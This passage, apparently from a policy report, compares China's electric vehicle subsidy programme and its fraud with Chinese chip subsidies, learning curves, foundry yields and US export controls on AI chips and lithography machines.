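| Rebates so large that a useless vehicle was profitable | Local top-ups capped at half the central rebate; phased cuts | Very cheap vehicles that still met the standards |

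For small buses, the lower rebates were at least as important as the inspections. The new central limit for a 6-to-8-metre bus without fast charging was 90,000 yuan, and the cap on local top-ups limited the total to 135,000 yuan. A year earlier, the central rebate alone could be almost twice that total.

The mileage rule was effective against idle fleets, but it also delayed payment to honest companies. A vehicle had to cover 30,000 kilometres before its manufacturer received the rebate. At 50 kilometres a day, that takes 600 days, during which the manufacturer had to finance the discount. In 2018 the government lowered the requirement to 20,000 kilometres, according to CGTN's *China Slash EV Subsidies* (2018). From 2019 it paid part of the rebate when the vehicle was registered, and owners had to refund that part if the vehicle did not reach 20,000 kilometres within two years, according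 to ICCT's *China announced 2019 subsidies for new energy vehicles* (2019).

The 2019 formula also made it harder to design a car around the rebate:

rebate = lower of (range amount, 550 yuan × battery capacity in kWh) × battery density factor × efficiency factor × ownership factor

The government paid the lower of two amounts, one based on range and the other on battery capacity, so a bigger battery didn't raise the subsidy unless the car also went further. The ownership factor was 1 for private cars and 0.7 for others, which reduced the reward for selling to a friendly company. The Roewe eRX5, a popular electric car, had received 49,500 yuan under the 2018 rules. Under the new formula, its range of 320 kilometres was worth 18,000 yuan and its 48 kWh battery 26,400. A density factor of 0.8 reduced the lower figure to 14,400 yuan.

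Correcting the policy disrupted the market in the short run. The government stopped paying rebates while it investigated in 2016, and the new rules confused buyers and manufacturers. Sales in January 2017 fell 74% from a year earlier, to 5,682 vehicles. The new rules also didn't end subsidy fraud. In 2025, officials were looking into dealers who registered new cars as sold and resold them as "zero-mileage used cars", possibly to claim trade-in rebates, according to TopAuto's *R2.15 billion problem for Chinese car brands*. But the known sums were small. Caixin's *Widespread Abuse Found in China’s Consumer Goods Subsidies* (2025) mentions 1.7 million yuan of false claims by five firms in Yunnan province.

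### A chip factory without chips

Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing (HSMC) began in late 2017 with a plan to invest 128 billion yuan ($18.5 billion) and make chips at 14 nm and 7 nm. It hired Chiang Shang-yi, a former head of research and development at TSMC, as chief executive. South China Morning Post's *China’s semiconductors* (2021) reports that the local district government paid in 200 million yuan, but the Beijing company that owned most of HSMC never paid the 1.8 billion yuan it had promised.

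In November 2019 a court froze HSMC's right to use part of its land because a contractor had not been paid. A month later the company held a ceremony for its first ASML lithography machine, and soon pledged it to a local bank as collateral for a loan of more than 500 million yuan. Chiang resigned in June 2020. The next month, a local government report showed that 112.3 billion yuan of the planned investment had never arrived. HSMC told its staff to resign in February 2021, according to Caixin's *Wuhan Gives Up on Troubled $18.5 Billion Chipmaking Project* (2021).

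The public loss at HSMC was far below the advertised $18.5 billion, since most of that money never existed. If the local report was right, at most 15.7 billion yuan arrived, and officials did not explain what happened to the public part of it, according to KrASIA's *Out of bargaining chips*. More than ten prominent government-backed chip projects failed within about two years, and in October 2020 the NDRC promised closer supervision of new entrants.

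### Unigroup and the Big Fund

Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip group linked to Tsinghua University, collapsed on a much larger scale. It expanded quickly with borrowed money and defaulted on a bond in November 2020, when it owed more than 200 billion yuan. A government-led consortium took control in 2022, according to Bamboo Works' *Zhao Weiguo gets suspended death sentence*.

On 14 May 2025, a court in Jilin province sentenced Unigroup's former chairman, Zhao Weiguo, to death with a two-year reprieve. Zhao had taken more than 470 million yuan of state assets by arranging for an associate's companies to buy, at a low price, property that Unigroup should have bought (Cui (2025), in *Chip-making company head sentenced to death for embezzlement*). The theft was equal to less than 0.3% of the group's debts. Unigroup failed mainly because it borrowed too much for businesses that earned too little, which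 could also have happened under an honest chairman.

The authorities also investigated people who invested the Big Fund's money. Lu Jun had run Sino IC Capital, the fund's only asset manager. In January 2023 the Communist Party expelled Lu for taking bribes, embezzlement and abuse of power, the South China Morning Post reported. Two months later a ministry official, Zhang Xin, replaced Ding Wenwu as the fund's president, almost nine months after investigators opened a case against Ding (Caixin's *China’s Scandal-Plagued Semiconductor ‘Big Fund’ Gets New Chief* (2023)). These cases show that corrupt people had influence over the fund's investments, but it is much harder to establish how much worse the investments were as a result.

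### Data centres without customers

Local governments and inexperienced investors rushed to build AI data centres in 2023 and 2024, and by early 2025 many stood largely empty, much like the idle cars. Some were in remote places with cheap power but few customers nearby, and others had chips or networks that did not suit AI companies' needs. The NDRC's warning in July 2026 against another rush suggests that officials still see a risk of overbuilding, even though good AI chips are scarce.

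Cheap land and loans reward a company for building a data centre, whether or not anyone uses it. Electricity discounts carry less of this risk because an idle centre uses little power. The closest equivalent to the mileage rule would be to pay a subsidy only after unrelated customers had bought a minimum number of hours of computing. The customers would have to be unrelated because an operator could otherwise rent its chips to a sister company, just as carmakers sold vehicles to phantom buyers.

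### Why a bad chip project is harder to catch

An inspector can count cars, read their mileage and open their battery packs, and does not need to check every car. If 5% of a company's claims are false, a random check of 60 vehicles has a 95% chance of finding at least one false claim. This works because the claims are numerous and similar, and the inspector can easily tell whether each one is true.

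A new chip plant is a single project, and like a research project it may produce nothing for years even if everyone involved is honest and competent. If a project to develop a lithography machine fails, the engineers may have failed at something very difficult or the managers may have wasted the money. An official would need to understand the technology almost as well as the company does to tell which happened. Schindowski and colleagues add that Chinese firms often hire specialists to deal with the many subsidy programmes, so a good application may mainly reflect skill at writing applications.

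Finished chips are easier to judge, but not as easy as cars. A chip's advertised speed is its maximum under ideal conditions, and its speed in real work also depends on memory, software and how well thousands of chips work together. A large customer can measure this over several months. But a state-owned data centre that has to buy Chinese chips gains little by publicising bad results, and the foundry may be the only one that knows how many chips it threw away.

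The early public warnings came from an unpaid contractor at HSMC and from bondholders at Unigroup. Creditors like these notice missed payments even if they know nothing about chips, but they notice trouble much later if state banks keep lending. Technical failure at an advanced plant with Beijing's full support might therefore stay hidden for longer than it did at HSMC.

### Whether scandal predicts failure

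Large-scale fraud did not stop the electric vehicle industry from growing. Cheats may have taken 30% of central rebates up to 2015, but sales of new energy vehicles grew about fiftyfold over the next ten years. Most of the money still went to companies that built vehicles, and the companies punished in 2016 were mainly bus makers that mattered little to the later boom in private cars.

Similarly, in the chip industry, the Big Fund's first round, whose managers were later accused of corruption, financed the memory maker YMTC, now one of China's most successful chip companies. YMTC was also part of Unigroup, according to Notebookcheck. Even HSMC left something useful behind, because its engineers quickly found jobs at other chip companies.

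How much a scandal should change a forecast depends on how often successful programmes have scandals too:

odds of success after a scandal = odds before × (chance of a scandal if the programme succeeds ÷ chance if it fails)

Scandals are probably common in any Chinese programme that spends this much money this quickly, whether or not it succeeds, which would make them weak evidence of failure. As an invented example, if a programme has a 50% chance of success, and scandals occur in 80% of successful programmes and 90% of failed ones, a scandal lowers the chance of success only to 47%.

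Fraud could still do more damage in chips than it did in vehicles. A city that paid Gemsea for imaginary buses wasted its money, but BYD and hundreds of other manufacturers kept producing vehicles. Only a few companies can make advanced chips or lithography machines, and if managers at one of them hid a technical failure, many other firms would be making plans that relied on technology that didn't work. The government is also likely to discover fraud later in chips than it did in vehicles. It investigated the vehicle rebates and rewrote the rules within about a year, but the Big Fund had been investing for almost eight years before investigators opened a case against its president.

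## How production experience lowers costs in batteries and in chips

Even a wasteful subsidy can eventually pay off if factories learn to make products more cheaply as they produce more of them, which economists call learning by doing. This happened with batteries, and much of the case for buying immature Chinese chips depends on it happening again at SMIC. Chipmakers learn from experience, but much of what they learn comes from foreign firms, and the companies they are trying to catch up with are also learning.

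### The learning curve

The usual formula relates the cost of a unit to the total number of units made so far:

C(Q) = C0 × (Q ÷ Q0)^(−b)

Here C0 is the unit cost when total output is Q0, C(Q) is the cost when total output has reached Q, and b measures how fast the cost falls. Every doubling of total output cuts the cost by the same percentage, the learning rate:

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

For lithium-ion battery cells, Our World in Data puts the learning rate at 19%, which makes b about 0.30. Suppose a company's cells cost $200 per kilowatt-hour once it has made 10 gigawatt-hours in total. The cost falls to $162 at 20 gigawatt-hours, $131 at 40 and $106 at 80. If the company makes 10 gigawatt-hours every year, the first doubling takes one year, the second two and the third four. Costs therefore fall fastest when a product is new, and the decline soon slows if the company stops increasing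 its annual output.

The price of battery cells fell from about $9,200 per kilowatt-hour in 1991 to $78 in 2024, according to IntelliNews' *Battery costs have declined by 99% in the last three decades*. Complete packs averaged $108 in 2025, 8% less than a year earlier, according to BloombergNEF figures in thinc.blog's *Chart of the Week* (2026). Pack prices have fallen every year since 2010 except 2022.

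But the 19% does not measure how much making more batteries lowers their price. Total output and the amount of battery research both rise every year, so prices would follow total output closely even if research caused the entire decline. A government that pays for extra production needs to know how much of the decline comes from production itself.

### How much battery makers learned

Experience matters in battery making because the process has hundreds of settings, and tiny impurities can ruin a cell. Engineers often have to find good settings by trial because they can't work them out from theory alone. Tesla and Panasonic's factory in Nevada scrapped 80% to 90% of its cells after it opened in 2017, and took years to cut this to 15%. A factory has to start almost seven cells to get one good one when it scraps 85%, but fewer than 1.2 when it scraps 15%.

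Barwick, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Drive Down the Cost*, tried to separate this kind of learning from everything else that made batteries cheaper. Their data cover sales, prices and battery suppliers for electric models in 13 countries from 2013 to 2020, about 95% of the world market. Battery makers keep their costs secret, so the researchers inferred them from car prices:

price of car = battery cost + other costs + battery maker's margin + carmaker's margin

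They first estimated how strongly buyers react to prices, which limits the margin a carmaker can charge. They then modeled the bargaining between carmakers and battery makers to estimate the battery makers' margins. These two margins let them estimate the cost of the battery.

Comparing these costs directly with experience would exaggerate the effect of learning, because efficient firms sell more batteries and so gain more experience. The researchers therefore looked for experience that came from government policy. A supplier whose batteries went into heavily subsidised cars sold more of them, however efficient it was. China's rule limiting rebates to cars with approved domestic batteries similarly increased sales for CATL and BYD. The researchers also accounted for technical progress across the industry, economies of scale, raw material prices and carmakers' own experience.

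Barwick and colleagues first estimated the learning rate at 7.5% and later revised it to 9.2%. At 9.2%, the company in the example would get its costs down to $150 after three doublings, instead of $106. This rate is about half the Our World in Data figure, but it relates each supplier's estimated costs to its own output, whereas Our World in Data relates prices to world output. The lower rate is the better guide to what a subsidy can achieve by getting one company to produce more.

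SCCEI's *It's Not Just Subsidies*, a brief from a Stanford University research centre, also reports revised results for what lowered battery costs between 2013 and 2020. Learning explains 42% of the fall, and industry-wide technical progress explains 34%. Changes in battery chemistry, raw material prices and scale account for the rest.

Learning also made subsidies much more effective. Lower prices brought more sales, which gave battery makers more experience and lowered prices again. Without learning, subsidies in the 13 countries would have added 0.83 million sales over the period. Learning without subsidies would have added 2.83 million, and the two together added 6.06 million. With learning, subsidies therefore added 3.23 million sales, almost four times as many as without it. The earlier estimate that Chinese rebates cost 98,000 yuan for each extra car leaves out this effect, so it probably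 overstates their long-run cost.

The state also has a reason to pay for learning instead of leaving it to companies, which produce less than would be best for everyone when they keep little of the benefit from what they learn. In the first version of their paper, Barwick and colleagues estimated that CATL kept only 22% of the economic benefit from its own extra learning. Carmakers and car buyers got much of the rest through lower prices.

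The benefit of China's domestic battery rule depended on its timing. In 2016 Chinese suppliers provided the batteries for under 70% of the electric models sold in China, and by 2019 for nearly 90%. Outside China, their share of models rose from almost nothing in 2016 to 11% in 2020. Chinese drivers paid more at first, because the rule moved production from Japanese and South Korean firms to Chinese firms, whose costs were then higher. Barwick and colleagues calculate that introducing the rule five years later would have left China worse off. By then the learning curve was flatter, and battery makers would have gained less than consumers lost.

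### What foundries learn, and from whom

In *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (2024), Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues used a similar approach for chips, inferring foundries' costs from a survey of what chip designers pay for wafers. The paper's February 2026 revision uses 17,089 responses from 2004 to 2019, covering about a fifth of the wafers that foundries made for designers without factories. It excludes memory chips. The survey identifies a foundry's country but not its name, so the researchers treat each country as a single company, in effect TSMC for Taiwan and SMIC for China.

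They let a foundry learn in three ways:

experience = own output with the process + α × own output with other processes + μ × foreign output with the process

If α is zero, making 28 nm chips doesn't help a foundry make 7 nm chips, and if μ is zero, SMIC learns nothing from TSMC. The estimated learning rate depends heavily on which of these terms the model includes, and it has changed a lot between versions. The middle column comes from slides by Goldberg, Juhasz and colleagues (2025), *International Spillovers of Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*.

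| What counts as experience | 2024 | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own output with the same process | 3.4% | 10% | 4.5% |
| Also own output with other processes | 4.7% | 12% | 12.4% |
| Also foreign output with the same process | about 8% | 44% | 22.3% |

In 2024 Goldberg and colleagues concluded that foundries learned surprisingly little. Their 2026 estimate of 22% fits what the industry believes and an older study of memory chips, which found rates of 20% to 30%. But the estimate is clearly fragile, since it went from 8% to 44% and back down to 22% in two years. The paper's current abstract focuses on measuring subsidies and no longer mentions it. In all three versions, however, learning looks much stronger when foreign output counts as experience.

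That result comes from the prices latecomers charge. When 90 nm chips were new, Taiwanese and Japanese foundries charged high prices that fell quickly. China entered later at a much lower price, which then fell slowly. If SMIC learned only from its own wafers, its slowly falling price would suggest that it learned very little. The researchers think it started with low costs because it had already benefited from what others had learned. They cannot rule out that China instead subsidised the early wafers, but latecomers in other countries also started with low prices.

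In the 2026 estimates, a foundry learns about seven times as much from one of its own wafers as from a foreign one. But the rest of the world usually makes far more than seven times as many. Suppose a Chinese foundry has made 100,000 wafers with a process, and foreign foundries have made 2 million. With μ at 0.138, the foreign wafers are worth 276,000 of its own, so its experience comes to 376,000 wafers. If it could learn nothing from abroad, it would have only 100,000, and its costs would be higher by a factor of

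(376,000 ÷ 100,000)^0.364 = 1.62

The wafer numbers are invented, and the example leaves out what the foundry learned from other processes. It also overstates what China could lose now on older processes, because SMIC's engineers will keep what they have already learned. China would lose the most on new processes that foreign firms have mastered and SMIC has not.

Goldberg and colleagues cannot tell how the knowledge spreads. TSMC helps the toolmaker ASML improve its machines, which ASML then sells to other foundries. Chip designers take what they learn at one foundry to the next, and engineers change employers. *The Battle over Knowledge* (Alfaro, Chen and Javorcik, 2026) distinguishes codified, tacit and organisational knowledge (roughly, what a firm can write down, what its people know how to do, and how it works as a whole). These spread through different channels, and governments can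 control some more easily than others. Goldberg and colleagues also found no country in the industry's history, other than the United States, that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology.

Chinese battery makers did more of their learning at home. They sold mainly to Chinese carmakers, in the world's largest electric vehicle market, and their own output was enough to lower their costs quickly. They also benefited from technical progress elsewhere, which Barwick and colleagues count separately from learning, and no foreign government was trying to keep that progress from them.

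### Why large AI chips are the hardest to learn on

Much of what a foundry learns shows up in its yield. In the simple model of random defects, yield = e^(−D × A), a chip's area counts as much as the number of defects per square centimetre, so the same process can give very different yields for small and large chips. A chip of 1 square centimetre is about the size of a phone processor, and one of 6.5 is a large AI processor:

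| Defects per cm² | Yield of a 1 cm² chip | Yield of a 6.5 cm² chip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 67% | 7% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 52% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 72% |

A foundry with 0.4 defects per square centimetre can sell two-thirds of its phone chips and use the income to keep improving its process. If it made only AI processors, it would have to discard 93 of every 100, so it would need to fund its early production from very little income or find outside funding.

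Engineers also learn less about what went wrong from large chips. A wafer holds about 640 of the small chips but only about 83 of the large ones. When a chip fails, engineers have to search 1 square centimetre for the fault if it is small and 6.5 square centimetres if it is large, and a large chip may have several faults. Foundries reduce this problem with inspection machines and test circuits, but they still learn a great deal from which finished chips fail.

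Foundries like to start a new process with small chips because each one is less likely to contain a defect. SMIC can do this with Huawei's phone processors. These compete with AI chips for wafers, but making them helps SMIC find and remove defects in a process that both use. AI chips gain more from this improvement because they are larger. Cutting defects from 0.2 to 0.1 per square centimeter nearly doubles the number of working AI processors on a wafer, but adds only about a tenth to the number of working phone chips.

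Designers can avoid part of the problem by building a processor from two smaller pieces. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, a piece of 3.25 square centimetres has a yield of 52%. The manufacturer tests the pieces and joins only the good ones, so about half the silicon ends up in a product instead of about a quarter. But packaging is harder, and data moves more slowly between the pieces than within a single chip.

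The formula is only a rough guide. Real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more large chips free of defects than the formula predicts. But a badly adjusted machine or a design that doesn't suit the process can ruin chips even without random defects.

### What is known about SMIC's yields

SMIC does not publish yields for its advanced processes, and the best-known estimates come from press reports citing anonymous sources. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that SMIC's yield at 7 nm and 5 nm was less than a third of TSMC's. That November, Reuters reported a yield of about 20% for Huawei's Ascend 910C and about 50% for the older 910B. In February 2025 the Financial Times put the yield of Huawei's latest AI chips at close to 40%, up from 20% a year earlier, and said Huawei was aiming for 60%.

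These numbers may not all measure the same thing. A company can count a chip with a few broken circuits as a failure, or switch off the broken parts and sell it as a slower model. It can also measure yield before or after packaging. With those doubts in mind, the yield formula gives a rough idea of how clean the process would have to be for a chip of 6.5 square centimetres:

| Yield | Defects per cm² |
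|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 40% | 0.14 |
| 60% | 0.08 |
| 90% | 0.016 |

Raising the yield from 20% to 40% means removing over 40% of the defects, and so does raising it from 40% to 60%. If the Financial Times was right about Huawei's progress, SMIC was learning quickly in 2024, even without EUV machines. As the last row shows, a 90% yield on a chip this large would take an extraordinarily clean process. The 90% that people often quote for TSMC therefore probably describes smaller chips or includes chips with some circuits switched off, so comparing it with SMIC's yield could mislead.

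Comparing yields across different processes can mislead even more. In the survey that Goldberg and colleagues used, all reported Chinese orders from 2005 to 2008 had yields above 75%, compared with 89% of Taiwanese orders. SMIC was mostly making older chips that the industry already knew how to make, while TSMC was working on the newest ones, so China's higher share did not mean that SMIC was ahead.

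The evidence for 2026 is less direct. The number of chip designers competing to use SMIC's 7 nm process suggests that its yield is good enough for customers who have few alternatives. The yields of SMIC's newer processes are not yet good enough even for them.

### Catching up with companies that also learn

A company's costs can fall every year without its getting any closer to the leader. If two companies are on the same learning curve and learn only from their own production,

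follower's cost ÷ leader's cost = (leader's total output ÷ follower's total output)^b

If a leader and a follower both double their total output, the ratio of their costs stays the same, so the follower has to grow faster in percentage terms to catch up. A higher learning rate widens the cost gap because experience then lowers costs more. With a tenth of the leader's experience, a follower's costs are about 40% higher than the leader's at the 9.2% rate for batteries, and 2.3 times as high at the 22.3% rate for chips. Knowledge from abroad narrows this gap, so SMIC has a lot to lose if it is cut off from that knowledge.

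Battery makers were catching up with technology that was improving fairly slowly, and they could sell their products long before they matched it. The average range of the battery-electric models on sale rose from 105 kilometres in 2013 to only 206 in 2020. A mediocre battery was good enough for a city bus, a taxi or a cheap small car, and the revenue from each sale funded more production experience. Chinese companies could also compete without the most energy-dense battery. Many used lithium iron phosphate, which is cheaper but stores less energy for its weight. Its share of the world market rose from 6% in 2020 to 40% in 2023, mainly because of its low cost.

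TSMC is a much faster-moving target because it brings out a new process every few years and carries much of its experience over from the last one. Before it began making 7 nm chips in volume, it told investors that it expected their yield to improve even faster than at 16 nm. It also keeps its prices down to win orders and gain experience. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that Taiwanese wafers would have cost 9% more if TSMC had ignored the value of learning, compared with 5% for Chinese wafers. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, had used the same strategy at Texas Instruments, cutting prices every quarter even when customers didn't ask.

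An AI company cares about the cost of computing rather than the cost of a wafer, and that target moves because of better chip designs as well as better factories. If Chinese suppliers cut the cost of a given amount of computing by 20% a year, and Nvidia and TSMC cut it by 30%, the Chinese cost rises relative to the foreign one by a factor of

0.8 ÷ 0.7 = 1.14

each year. After five years, Chinese computing would cost a third of what it did at the start, but the gap with Nvidia would have almost doubled. The percentages are invented. Still, they show why good news about SMIC's yields need not mean that China is catching up.

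The cycle that made battery subsidies so effective is also weaker for advanced chips. Battery makers could build more factories when rebates raised demand, but SMIC cannot fill the orders it already has, so another subsidy for buyers gives it no more experience. Spreading the work over several foundries would slow learning further. If two foundries each make half the wafers and share no knowledge, each is one doubling of cumulative output behind a single foundry making them all. At a learning rate of 22.3%, each would have costs 29% higher than the single foundry's. A second source of 7 nm chips would give designers more choice, but costs would fall more slowly unless Huawei or the government got the foundries to share what they know.

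Older chips, at 28 nm and above, are much more like batteries because the technology changes slowly and Chinese foundries can get most of the machines they need. Ho argues that subsidies for products that use chips, including electric vehicles, phones and drones, create the demand that lets Chinese chipmakers expand and lower their costs. The success of the vehicle programme may therefore have directly helped the chip programme, though mainly with chips that are no use for training AI models.

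Whether SMIC catches up with TSMC matters less for the supply of AI chips within China. If SMIC raises its yield from 20% to 40%, it gets twice as many working processors from the same wafers, without new machines. Doubling the yield again, to 80%, would require a defect rate of only 0.03 per square centimetre for a chip of 6.5 square centimetres. After that, even a perfect process would increase output by only another quarter, so any large increase would have to come from more wafers or smaller chips.

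## What export controls change

Making more wafers or smaller chips requires machines that foreign governments restrict Chinese companies from buying. China's battery and car makers never faced such restrictions.

### What the vehicle industry could buy

Chinese battery makers were already strong by 2010, and they could buy most of what they lacked. They imported coating and winding machines from Japan and South Korea until Chinese toolmakers could build their own. The research institutions that held the main patents on lithium iron phosphate batteries let Chinese companies use the chemistry without paying royalties on batteries sold in China.

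While China was building its electric vehicle industry, its companies could buy foreign technology companies. A123 Systems, an American developer of lithium iron phosphate batteries, had won a $249 million federal grant before it went bankrupt in 2012. Wanxiang, a Chinese maker of car parts, bought most of it a few months later for about $257 million, and the US committee that screens foreign investment for security risks approved the sale. A Chinese company that tried to buy a leading maker of chip machines today could not expect approval.

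Foreign carmakers also had good reason to delay selling electric cars, since each one that Volkswagen or Toyota sold was likely to replace a sale of one of its own petrol cars. Nvidia and TSMC have no older product to protect in this way.

No government tried to stop China from making electric cars. The American and European tariffs of 2024 came after China had built the world's largest electric vehicle industry. Those tariffs make finished Chinese cars more expensive abroad, whereas export controls keep factories from getting something they need for production.

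### How the controls tightened

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the American controls. Its foreign direct product rules can require an American licence for items made abroad with American technology or equipment. TSMC depends on American equipment, so the US government can decide which Chinese customers the company serves.

The early restrictions targeted particular companies and machines. The Dutch government held back an EUV machine that SMIC had ordered from ASML, and in 2020 the US government cut Huawei off from TSMC. Since October 2022 the controls have covered all of China.

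| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced AI chips, for machines going to advanced Chinese factories, and for Americans working there |
| 2023 | Japan and the Netherlands restrict more machines; the United States covers chips that Nvidia had redesigned to escape the first rule |
| December 2024 | HBM, more types of machine and 140 more listed organisations |
| January 2025 | Foundries must check who is behind an order for an advanced chip |
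| April–July 2025 | Washington restricts Nvidia's H20 chip and chip design software, then relents on both |
| September–November 2025 | Controls extend to companies majority-owned by listed ones, then Washington suspends the extension |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips |
| November 2026 | Limits on overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies |

The October 2022 rule restricted chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links but the same arithmetic speed as the restricted chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) restricted those chips too, by basing the limits on arithmetic alone. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has much slower arithmetic but very fast memory, so it runs trained models well.

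The 2022 rule set its limits for factories at 16 or 14 nm for processors, 18 nm for ordinary memory and 128 layers for flash memory. A Chinese company making older chips could still buy most machines. This made the rule harder to enforce, because many machines can make both old and new chips, and an inspector has to find out which a factory is really making.

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended American jurisdiction over foreign-made machines. It also added controls on HBM and clarified the controls on software keys, the codes that unlock a program or machine (Holland & Knight, 2024). A companion rule added 140 organisations to the Entity List, which names buyers that need a licence for American goods, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry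 and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its January 2025 rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), after the analysis firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor in 2024 and found silicon made by TSMC. Huawei had apparently obtained the silicon through another Chinese designer. Some of Huawei's early AI chips are therefore weak evidence of what SMIC can make.

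Washington has also eased controls in return for concessions. In May 2025 it told the three main suppliers of chip design software to stop selling to China without a licence, then withdrew the order about six weeks later. That September it extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones, which would have affected thousands of subsidiaries. After a truce in which Beijing eased its own limits on rare earth exports, Washington suspended the change from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). A Chinese chip company therefore has to plan for losing a supplier at a few days' notice, even one it can legally buy from today.

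### What Nvidia may sell to China now

The current policy for chips shipped to China comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January. It measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

BIS will consider an export licence for a chip if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The H200 and AMD's MI325X are under both limits. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, and BIS refuses licences for chips above the limits by default.

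The seller has to show that the exports will not delay deliveries to American customers, and that the buyer will keep unauthorised users from accessing the chips. Total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to users in the United States. An independent American laboratory must also test samples from every shipment, and the testing must take place in the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips travel to the United States, where a 25% tariff applies, before they go to China.

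The easier policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China (including Hong Kong) or Macau. BIS will consider an application to supply H200s for an Alibaba data centre in Hangzhou, but presumes it will refuse one for Alibaba's own data centre in Malaysia. The law firm Pillsbury notes that corporate structure alone can therefore rule out an application. BIS restated in May 2026 guidance that exporters need a licence to supply firms with Chinese headquarters or parents, wherever those firms operate (Bureau of Industry and Security (2026)).

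Companies applied to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists 75,000 Nvidia chips each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The records date from 11 May and list the chips as approved but not shipped, so they do not show how many arrived.

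Deliveries had begun by July, according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, AsiaOne reported. At an assumed $25,000 each, that is about 96,000 chips, which is hard to reconcile with the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. Those would cost $15 billion at the same price. Nvidia or its distributors may still own much of that stock, or the count may be too high. Under the 50% cap, 600,000 chips would also require at least 1.2 million delivered to American users.

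The November 2026 rule deals with computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents it as bringing remote access into line with the limits on shipping chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The limit is equal to

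12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H200 chips

and data centres that work together over a network count as one. A start-up could still rent enough to run a modest service, but a laboratory training a leading model needs many thousands of chips. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence.

The rule also requires licences for AI chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American buyers. The Commerce Secretary considers these countries to have a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). In one year, Washington made it easier to ship a fairly strong chip to China and harder to rent the same chip to a Chinese company elsewhere.

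### How far older lithography machines can go

Controls on machines matter more in the long run, because a country with enough good factories would not need Nvidia. The most important limit is on lithography. The finest pattern that one exposure can print is approximately

half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance at which lines repeat. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and k depends on the process, with a practical minimum of around 0.28. The best deep ultraviolet machines put water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35. These "immersion" machines can print a half-pitch of

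0.28 × 193 ÷ 1.35 = 40 nm

so their lines repeat every 80 nm. EUV machines reach a half-pitch of about 13 nm.

The tightest wires in a 7 nm process repeat about every 40 nm, half the spacing that one immersion exposure can print. Manufacturers reach that spacing with repeated patterning. In one method, they print lines 80 nm apart, coat the sides of each line with a thin film and remove the original lines. The two side coatings of each line remain, leaving twice as many lines, 40 nm apart. Repeating these steps gives lines 20 nm apart, close enough for a 5 nm process, where the wires repeat about every 30 nm.

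The method works, and TSMC's own first 7 nm process did without EUV. But it produces only parallel lines, so the factory needs further exposures to cut them into useful shapes, and each must line up with the earlier ones to within a few nanometres. Every exposure also takes time on a scarce machine:

wafers per month = machines × exposures per machine ÷ exposures per wafer

Suppose a hypothetical factory has ten immersion machines, each making 100,000 exposures a month. If a wafer needs 25 exposures, the factory can process 40,000 wafers a month. If a finer process needs 40 exposures, it can process only 25,000. If each exposure also ruins 0.5% of the remaining good chips, 88% survive 25 exposures and 82% survive 40, so the number of good chips falls by about 42%. The finer process recovers some of that loss because its chips are smaller and more fit on each wafer. This example shows why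 Chinese foundries can reach finer processes without EUV and still struggle to make enough chips.

SMIC seems to be in roughly this position. In December 2025, TechInsights found that Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor used a new SMIC process, N+3, that was denser than SMIC's 7 nm process but clearly less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Intel could buy any machine it wanted in the 2010s, but it still struggled badly with repeated patterning, and its 10 nm process was years late. Some of SMIC's difficulty therefore comes from the task itself and would remain if the controls were lifted.

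American lawmakers are now mainly targeting immersion machines. According to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026), the proposed MATCH Act would cover these machines and support for those already in China, and would give allies 150 days to adopt matching controls. A lithography machine needs spare parts, software and regular adjustment, so a ban on servicing could reduce production from machines that SMIC bought years ago. *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) reports that supporters want to attach the bill to the annual defence act and pass it before the end-of-year recess. The Dutch government and the European Commission object that Washington should negotiate export controls with its allies instead of imposing them.

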